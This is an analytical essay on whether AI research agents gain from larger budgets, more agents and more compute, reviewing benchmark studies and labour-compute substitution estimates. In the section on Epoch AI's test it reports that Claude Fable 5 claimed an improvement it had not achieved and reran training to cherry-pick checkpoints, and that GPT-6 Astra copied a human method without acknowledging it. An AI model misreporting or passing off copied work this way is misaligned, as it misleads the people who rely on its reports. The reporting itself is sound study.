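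The reallocation has other possible explanations. Researchers who could no longer use Astra may have moved the same experiments to other models, which could happen without a backlog of projects. A team that isn't charged for extra chips may also use them for work of little value, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean that chips are scarce. Reinforcement learning had also fallen sharply after 20 July while teams adapted to the new environment, so some of the increase in mid-August may have been a recovery that would have happened without the restrictions on Astra.

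The episode cannot show how research output depends on the amount of compute, because the total hardly changed. It also covers only one week and only reinforcement learning. Even with the same number of chips, progress may have slowed if experiments on weaker models taught researchers less about how to improve Astra.

The July shutdown could provide better evidence, because it reduced the total compute used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI could count the useful results each team produced in the following months and compare teams that lost chips with teams that did not. Researchers also spent part of that time rebuilding their workflows, so the comparison would overstate the effect of losing chips unless OpenAI could separate it from the effect of the rebuilding.

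## Larger budgets and more agents on a single problem

OpenAI's figures combine many projects, so a flat number of experiments could reflect a change in the projects as easily as a limit on what agents can do. Tests on a single problem remove that uncertainty. Researchers give an agent more money, time or computing power, or add more agents, and measure how the score changes. Trammell suggested a similar experiment with very large groups of agents, but nobody appears to have published one at that scale.

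### Score against budget

Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR drew early curves of this kind for AI research in *RE-Bench* (2024). Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours. The 32-hour scores are the best of several shorter attempts, so they reflect repeated attempts more than long effort.

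Those agents are long out of date, but METR (2026), in a July note on measuring agents, still describes the same pattern as typical. An agent's curve rises quickly and flattens early, while a person's keeps climbing. The note defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount.

METR applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. People had put about $250,000 worth of effort into the contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons in the low thousands of dollars for the models tested, which newer models had already overtaken.

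Human progress in the contest has not levelled off. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the October 2024 record as 24.9 minutes, so the time halved about every six months before then and about every four months afterwards. On a chart in minutes, the records would seem to approach a floor, because training time can't fall below zero. The records don't measure how much effort people put in, which may have grown.

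The expenditure horizon can change sharply when little else does. Suppose that an agent's score grows with the budget to the power a, and a person's with the budget to the power b, where b is larger. If a new model scores k times as high at every budget, its horizon grows by a factor of

k^(1/(b − a))

A model that scores 10% higher has a horizon 1.2 times as long if the exponents differ by 0.5, but 2.6 times as long if they differ by 0.1. METR warns of this instability and notes that the horizon has no finite value when agents do better than people at every budget.

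A flat curve can also result from how researchers run a test. An agent may plan differently for a week of work than for a day, so METR recommends telling agents their budget. Some tests cap the budget well below the point where scores level off. METR quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which limited agents to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process) in one set of tests because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate time horizons. Larger budgets raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierML, a benchmark described in EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026).

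### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a harder test, in which agents had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training instead of getting a better score on a familiar task (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and could not search the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars.

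Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 reported that it had.

These results are final scores, so they don't show how many GPU-hours either model had used when its progress stopped. The agents' behaviour suggests they got stuck before their budgets ran out. When they could not make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

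Such reruns can make the reported score rise with the budget even if the method never improves. If random variation follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Epoch AI excluded these gains, but it had to check the agents' work closely to find them.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better than the first two models but fell short of the human result. Astra got the highest score by partly copying SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. If so, a larger budget for brainstorming would not have been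 enough to match the human result.

The result concerns one human method and two models' attempts to match it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds two case studies that support the same conclusion. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

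### Better experiments at equal compute

Agents do much better when their work can be scored quickly and reliably. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

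Jaffe and Sherburn report a compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the experts needed to reach a given score divided by the GPU time a model needed to reach it. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much GPU time as the experts. The table compares each model's multiplier with its final score.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, best experts = 1 |
|---|---|---|
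| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold.

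Both trends can be right because the curves are so flat near the end of the budget. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' final score after about 17 of its 40 hours (40 divided by 2.3) and finished 14% above it. More than doubling its compute therefore raised its score by only 14%, an elasticity of

ln(1.14) / ln(2.3) ≈ 0.16

This figure is rough because it combines two averages that Jaffe and Sherburn calculate differently. On such a curve, each doubling of compute adds about 12% to the score, so even a slightly better model can match the old score with far less compute. The three-month doubling time measures how fast models save compute, and is a much weaker measure of how fast their results improve.

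A curve this flat can limit gains as much as a ceiling does. If the same elasticity applied to Epoch AI's problem, which is doubtful, Sol would need more than 100,000 times its budget to go from 15% of SDPO's gain to the full gain.

In RE-Bench, experts gained more than AI agents from a larger budget. If that were still true, Opus 5.5's advantage would shrink as the budget grew. But when Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended sooner, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every budget from 10 to 40 hours. On four tasks for which they plotted scores against total spending, Opus 5.5 outscored the experts for less money, so its expenditure horizon had no finite value. They found no clear sign that a longer test would have put the experts ahead, though 40 GPU-hours is far less than the 3,000 in Epoch AI's test.

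Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often spent the rest of their budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they test different parts of research. TasteVal's tasks usually take less than ten minutes to score, and agents can do well by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' submissions, and it found no component new to the literature in those or in the experts' submissions. TasteVal therefore shows little about whether people or agents are better at inventing methods.

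Agents also did worse without a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts in this comparison still had the scores to work with, so a comparison on equal terms might have favoured the model more.

### How a better model shifts a flat curve

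A new model can raise scores even where spending more on the old one achieves almost nothing. It may reach the same results with less compute, or it may solve parts of the problem that the old model could not solve with any amount of compute. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the old model levels off at 60 points and takes ten hours to get halfway there.

| Budget | Current model | Same ceiling, reached twice as fast | Ceiling 50% higher, same speed |
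|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 40 hours | 48 | 53 | 72 |
| 400 hours | 59 | 59 | 88 |

With the current model, going from 40 to 400 hours adds 11 points. Switching to the model with the higher ceiling adds 24 points with no extra hours. Greater speed helps at small budgets but makes almost no difference at 400 hours.

Both kinds of improvement occur in practice. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to infer an AI judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. Fable 5 did best with few scores, but it did not improve at the largest budget and levelled off near the older Opus 4.6. Its default behaviour may explain this more than its ability does, since the researchers found that models did not make full use of their budgets by default. A study of test-time computing by McFadyen and colleagues, which METR quotes, instead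 found that newer models had gained mainly "from greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency".

A better model also helps people who work with it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to make a training script run faster with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x. This was a pilot with a single task, and the speed-up doesn't show whether Fable 5 raised the best result people could reach with unlimited time.

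The difference affects when a company should spend. If each model's curve is flat but a much better model arrives every few months, buying ten times as many GPU-hours for today's model may achieve less than waiting for the next one. The company's results would then rise in steps, like the staggered logistic curves in the dispute over time horizons.

Making the same model think for longer can have a similar effect. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while its experiments ran, which made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute but cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain. In the attempts they reviewed, the model often predicted an experiment's result and listed the conditions under which it would stop.

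Good predictions save compute by letting researchers skip experiments whose results are already clear. This is a rare case in which the limit of a logistic curve can be measured. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation in training made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models had closed half of that gap, and a logistic fitted between the two levels reaches 90% of it by October 2030. The 0.21 limit is uncertain because it leaves out differences in how the coding agent implements the same instructions. If those differences add much noise, predictions will stop improving sooner.

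### Repeated attempts at the same problem

More money can also pay for many separate attempts instead of one long one. On Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the price of one expert attempt would buy about 32 attempts by the model. But those attempts would use 32 times as many GPU-hours, and none could learn from the others.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

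1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts, 92% with 50 and 99.4% with 100. The first attempt adds five percentage points and the hundredth adds only 0.03, because by then an earlier attempt has almost always succeeded. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which changes the shape of the curve. The next table gives the share of problems solved for three invented mixtures.

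| Attempts per problem | p is 10% for all | p is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, a quarter each | p is 10% for half, zero for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

In the second mixture, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about another quarter of the problems, even though the curve for any one problem levels off. Similarly, Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR also quotes, found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, solved almost no problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000, and over 30% with a million. On this kind of curve, output keeps rising for a long time, but each step takes ten times as many attempts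 as the last.

The third mixture has a ceiling at 50% because the model cannot solve the other half of the problems. After 100 attempts, further spending is wasted, and only a better model can raise the success rate. A better model can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed on problems that are hard but solvable. If it raises p from 0.01% to 1%, an even chance of success takes 69 attempts instead of about 6,900.

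A second ceiling comes from the difficulty of recognising a correct answer. Suppose that each attempt is right 1% of the time, and that an automatic checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 50%

More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they never raise this figure. Halving the checker's error rate would raise it to 67%. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Rerunning an agent until its code passes the tests would therefore still leave maintainers with many changes to reject.

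Without a checker, researchers often choose the most common answer. This works if the right answer is the one the model gives most often, and fails otherwise. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Brown and colleagues found that the gains from voting, and from another common method in which a second model rates the answers, levelled off beyond several hundred attempts.

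### Agents that work together

Separate attempts waste effort because no agent has access to what the others have tried. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Qian and colleagues instead arranged agents in networks where each agent refined its neighbours' work. They tested networks of more than a thousand agents, mostly with GPT-3.5, and found that quality followed a logistic curve as they added agents. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of general knowledge, short programs and software development, with agents arranged in chains, trees and less regular networks, and reports that the results "mostly" followed the logistic curve.

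This is the most direct evidence of a sigmoid in the number of agents, but an S shape does not by itself show that collaboration caused the rapid rise. Suppose a study repeatedly quadruples the number of agents, from 1 to 1,024, and spaces the results evenly on a chart. If the agents work separately and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%, 4%, 15%, 47%, 92% and then nearly 100%. That looks like a sigmoid, although the first agent adds more than any later one and none cooperate. To show that collaboration matters, researchers would have to compare a network of agents with the same number of separate attempts at the same total cost.

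*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared ways of organising agents more systematically. Its current version covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, across six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested a single agent against four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their answers, agents that were given work by a lead agent, agents that talked to each other without a leader, and agents that talked to each other and had a leader. All had the same tools and a comparable computing budget.

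Whether a team helped depended mainly on the task. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, a team with a leader scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions at the same time. On a planning task where every step depended on the one before, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

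That threshold makes sense, because a stronger agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination still uses part of the budget. It is a poor guide to large projects, though, since a task that one agent usually finishes doesn't need a team. Equal budgets are the right way to test whether a team uses a fixed amount of compute better than one agent. But a company that adds agents usually adds compute too, and a team that loses on an equal budget may still win with ten times as much.

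Average scores also rose with the strength of the underlying model under all five arrangements, for teams as well as for single agents. Nobody appears to have repeated Qian and colleagues' experiments on large networks with the models of late 2026, which can divide up work and check results far better than GPT-3.5 could. Both the height of the plateau and the number of agents needed to reach it could now be quite different.

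Two studies from 2026 instead examine why the returns to more agents diminish. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Its key parameter, β, can be estimated from a small trial. A β near zero means a hard ceiling, and a positive β means that further agents still add something. If agents share a model, they may also share its mistakes. In the standard statistical formula for averaging n equally correlated estimates, the number of independent estimates they are worth is

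n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

where r is the correlation between any two. With r at 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and 100 agents are worth 4.8, while the ceiling is 5. Lowering r to 0.1, perhaps by mixing models from different companies, would double the ceiling. At a team size of 100, that would help much more than adding another 900 identical agents.

The other study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), measured the overhead of coordination when agents built applications together. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose, but total use kept increasing, so a team of eight did not use the fewest tokens overall. Suppose, as in Brooks's argument about human teams, that agents split a fixed amount of work and every pair also exchanges the same number of messages. If use per agent is lowest at eight, a team of eight uses 1.9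 times as many tokens in total as one agent would, and a team of 16 uses almost five times as many. A larger team may still be worthwhile if it finishes sooner or produces better software, but token counts don't measure speed or quality.

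## Whether research compute limits what more AI labour can do

Even a perfectly coordinated team of AI agents has to test its ideas, and testing a new way to train AI models requires chips. If a lab's research compute stays fixed while its AI labour keeps growing, well-chosen experiments will eventually keep all the chips busy, and extra labour will have little left to improve. This compute-bottleneck argument would apply even if AI did all of the researchers' work and was at least as good as people at every part of it.

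Both sides accept that extra labour yields less and less when compute is fixed. They disagree about whether the gains have a ceiling and, if so, whether that ceiling is two or a thousand times today's pace.

### Labour and compute as two quantities

Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, has no ceiling. The CES function gives versions that do. Let L be labour and K research compute, each as a multiple of its starting level. The pace of research is then

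pace = [0.55·L^ρ + 0.45·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before

At σ = 1 this is Greenblatt's formula. At σ = 0.5, with compute fixed at K = 1, it simplifies to

pace = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45)

which never exceeds 1/0.45, or 2.22. The table shows the pace of research when only labour grows.

| σ | 2x labour | 4x | 16x | 256x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.70 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 2.22 |
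| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 6.4 |
| 0.83 | 1.45 | 2.04 | 3.79 | 9.96 | 54 |
| 1 (power law) | 1.46 | 2.14 | 4.59 | 21 | none |

As with coding speed, the curves are hard to tell apart at first. Their results are within 6% of each other when labour doubles, but range from 2 to 21 times the original pace when it increases 256-fold.

The gains also depend on labour's weight. Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of a frontier lab's research spending. If a lab divides its spending optimally, each input's share equals its weight, so labour's weight would be about a third instead of 0.55. The ceiling at σ = 0.5 would then be only 1.5, and even under the power law, 16 times the labour would give only 2.5 times the pace. But labs often can't hire good researchers as fast as they would like,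 and in that case labour's share of spending understates its weight.

METR measured a pace at Anthropic of about 1.9 times the old one, which is already close to the ceiling of 2.22 at σ = 0.5. At that σ, a lab would need 7 times its original labour to reach a pace of 1.9 and 21 times to reach 2.1, compared with 3.2 and 3.9 times under the power law. A rise in Anthropic's pace to 2.5 with no extra compute would refute the ceiling of 2.22, but not the ceiling of 6.4 at σ = 0.7.

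The test is hard to apply. Anthropic keeps adding chips, and in the CES formula the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so only acceleration beyond what the extra chips explain would count. METR also measured overall progress, not research alone. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress that is 1.9 times as fast means research is 2.35 times as fast, which is already above the ceiling. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether research is above the ceiling.

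### When the scarce input can move

The formula Kwa used for researchers who code faster gives larger gains from the same numbers. With a weight of 0.55 and σ at 0.5, a 16-fold speed-up yields 2.9 times the output instead of 2.06, and the ceiling is 4.9 instead of 2.22. This is because Kwa's researchers move the hours they save to other work, which increases the scarce input, whereas a lab can't turn surplus labour into chips.

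Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows the same effect when people are the scarce input. In this model research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. As AI takes those over, people move to the rest. However abundant AI labour becomes, research can reach at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. That is Kwa's ceiling with α in place of β. If AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 4. If people instead stayed spread over all the tasks, including the automated ones, it would be 2. Tadepalli leaves compute for experiments out of the model, so this is a limit set by people and not by chips.

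A lab can move compute from agents to experiments because both run on the same chips. If agents become more efficient, the lab can get the same AI labour from fewer chips and use the rest for experiments. How much this helps depends on how many chips the agents were using. If they used a tenth, freeing half of those would add only about 6% to the compute for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no public data on the agents' share. However, they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, so labs may soon have more compute to move.

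### Two estimates of σ from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer σ from what AI companies bought. They gathered figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. If companies minimise their costs, the CES function implies

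ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58 (95% interval about 1.3 to 3.9), so each halving in the relative price of compute went with about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips does not limit what more AI labour can do.

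Whitfill and Wu then changed one of the inputs. They reasoned that labs may need experiments close in size to their largest training runs, so they used the number of such experiments a lab can run, measured as research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (about −0.9 to 0.7). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

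An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages, the largest training runs grow tenfold, and a company ends up with ten times as much research compute per employee. If the input is measured in compute, its price has halved and the quantity per employee has risen tenfold, so σ = ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3. If it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, its price relative to wages has risen fivefold and the company still buys as many per employee as before, so σ = 0.

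The split persists when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or the way they calculate prices.

| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe all of these results as qualitatively similar, but the estimates in the left-hand column are less stable than that suggests. The data from 2020 onwards, which are the most relevant today, give an interval for σ of roughly 0.2 to 2.7, so compute and labour could be either complements or substitutes. With the other set of compute prices, σ falls below 1, to 0.89, but with the weights used above this would still put the ceiling at almost 800 times the present pace.

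The right-hand column has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024 and assumed the same ratio of one to three everywhere. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show companies choosing to run more or fewer. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Even the ratio for OpenAI is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

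The first estimate is probably too high. Better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with less compute, so the true price of an experiment of fixed quality fell faster than the price of chips. Correcting for this would lower the estimate towards 1, but not below it. Whitfill and Wu also note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely.

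More data of the same kind might not help much, because staff, chips and training runs have all grown together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, shows that the distinction between labour and compute matters little while they keep growing together. Its main model treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, and predicts that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. Adding human labour in Cobb-Douglas form changes the predicted fall from 50% to about 45%. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 estimates inconclusive.

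### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

There is no reliable estimate of σ for AI research, so people have borrowed one from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that this value would cap research at about six times its present pace if labour and compute had equal weights. Economists' estimates of σ for other inputs range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

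Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research, partly because a lab needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If researchers make their algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. With abundant labour, a lab can also design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or find a smaller version that answers the same question. A washing-machine factory has few such options. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts with less than half their GPU time. This is a small example of labour saving compute, though each attempt used only one chip.

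The borrowed estimates have other weaknesses. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but the debate concerns increases of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the company's best, and their median answer was six times. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise around whatever they have in abundance, and fast AI researchers might do this in a lab within weeks.

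Davidson settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1, largely because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausibly low. Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers could not make progress even ten times as fast, and doubts any ceiling below 30 times. Conversations with AI researchers informed this judgement, but someone with the opposite intuition could accept the low ceiling instead.

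The range of σ also leaves more uncertainty than Davidson suggests. The essay describes the difference between the two ends of the range as minor until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the essay's formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by 10 at σ = 0.83 and by 32 at σ = 1.

Davidson's last argument is that a lab needs only one good way around the bottleneck. If large experiments need too much compute, it might improve the software around its models or produce better training data. But some of these alternatives have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's potential, which no amount of labour can improve by more than a factor of two. They also point out that a version of Amdahl's law applies when two necessary processes both use compute.

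### What past growth in compute implies

The CES function has the same form for both inputs, so if more labour can't raise the pace beyond 2.22 without more compute, more compute can't raise it beyond 1/0.55, or 1.82, without more labour. Greenblatt argues that this is inconsistent with the history of AI research. By Greenblatt's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The number of people doing frontier research grew by only three or four orders of magnitude. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, one of them should have become almost useless during that time.

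If labour and compute are in balance today with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and labs had a hundredth of the compute and a tenth of the labour a few years ago, then doubling the number of researchers back then would have sped up progress by only 6%. That is hard to believe, because labs were competing for researchers at the time. A σ below 1 also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, and Greenblatt says they have not done so.

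Both objections are much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown about as fast as the labs' total compute or faster, so the number of experiments a lab can run at, say, 1% of the size of its largest model has not risen by orders of magnitude. Labs would have had to keep increasing their spending on compute just to hold that number steady. If effective labour grew tenfold relative to such experiments and σ were 0.7, the gain from another doubling of labour would fall from 43% to 22%. Researchers would still be well worth hiring, but they would complain about a lack of chips, which is roughly what happens.

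Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because labs also hired many more researchers, who could have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

The dispute then depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Training with human feedback, which made chatbots useful, might have shown no benefit on a model as weak as GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was worth a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. If so, many improvements have their full effect only in large models, and a lab that tested everything on small ones would miss some of them. However, labs may have found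 such improvements because they were looking for ways to improve the ever larger models they were building. A lab short of compute could look for different improvements, or settle for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size.

Greenblatt finds a one-sided limit more plausible than the symmetric one. Under this limit, more compute would always speed up research, but more labour could multiply the pace only up to some maximum, such as tenfold, whatever the amount of compute. This fits the historical record, in which adding chips has kept helping. If the power law held up to that maximum, a lab would reach it with about 66 times its present labour. Oddly, the model implies that a lab whose labour and compute grow in step eventually gains nothing from further labour. Greenblatt doubts that the limit is as low as tenfold.

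### A slow lab and a fast one

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment about slow corporations addresses the same question. Its three labs have the same total compute, 10 million years of work by Nvidia H100 chips, but very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow lab | Ordinary lab | Automated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
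| Their ability | today's median | a normal mix | the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated lab represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The original post's guess is that the ordinary lab would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow lab achieves. By symmetry, the automated lab should be at least ten times as productive as the ordinary one, with a best guess of 20 times.

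With a low σ, the effects of adding and removing labour are not symmetric. If σ is 0.5, the formula implies that a lab with a fiftieth of the labour would be 28 times slower, while one with 50 times the labour would be only 2.2 times faster. The power law gives a factor of 8.6 in both directions. Greenblatt and Lifland consider it suspicious that the bend in the curve should lie exactly where human researchers happen to be. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly could wrongly claim that the bend lies at their own level.

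The aliens could find out, though, from how much their researchers want more chips. In their position, the formula implies that doubling the chips would speed up research by less than 1%, so their researchers would have little reason to ask for more. Researchers on Earth ask for more all the time, and labs pay a great deal for both chips and people, which suggests that neither input is far more plentiful than the other. It would not be surprising for labs to be near the bend, since a company buys more of whichever input is holding it back.

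That explanation works for the number of researchers but not for their speed or ability. Companies can't hire someone who thinks 50 times as fast at any salary, so they have never been able to choose a balance between speed of thought and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland's suspicion therefore remains somewhat plausible for the kind of labour that AI may provide.

How much the slow lab loses depends on its methods. A company using today's methods would waste most of its 500 million chips in a week. One that had always had few people and many chips would have automated much of its search for good designs, so it would lose less from having so little labour, and the symmetrical gain for the automated lab would also be smaller.

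### Estimates from researchers at AI companies

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. The copies would run on additional chips, while compute for research and training would keep growing at its usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. The table converts their estimates into speed-ups.

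| Researcher | Next 3 to 5 years of normal progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 2–2.5x | 3x |
| 2 | 3.3x | | |
| 3 | | | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 2.5–3.3x | |
| 5 | 3x | 5–10x | |

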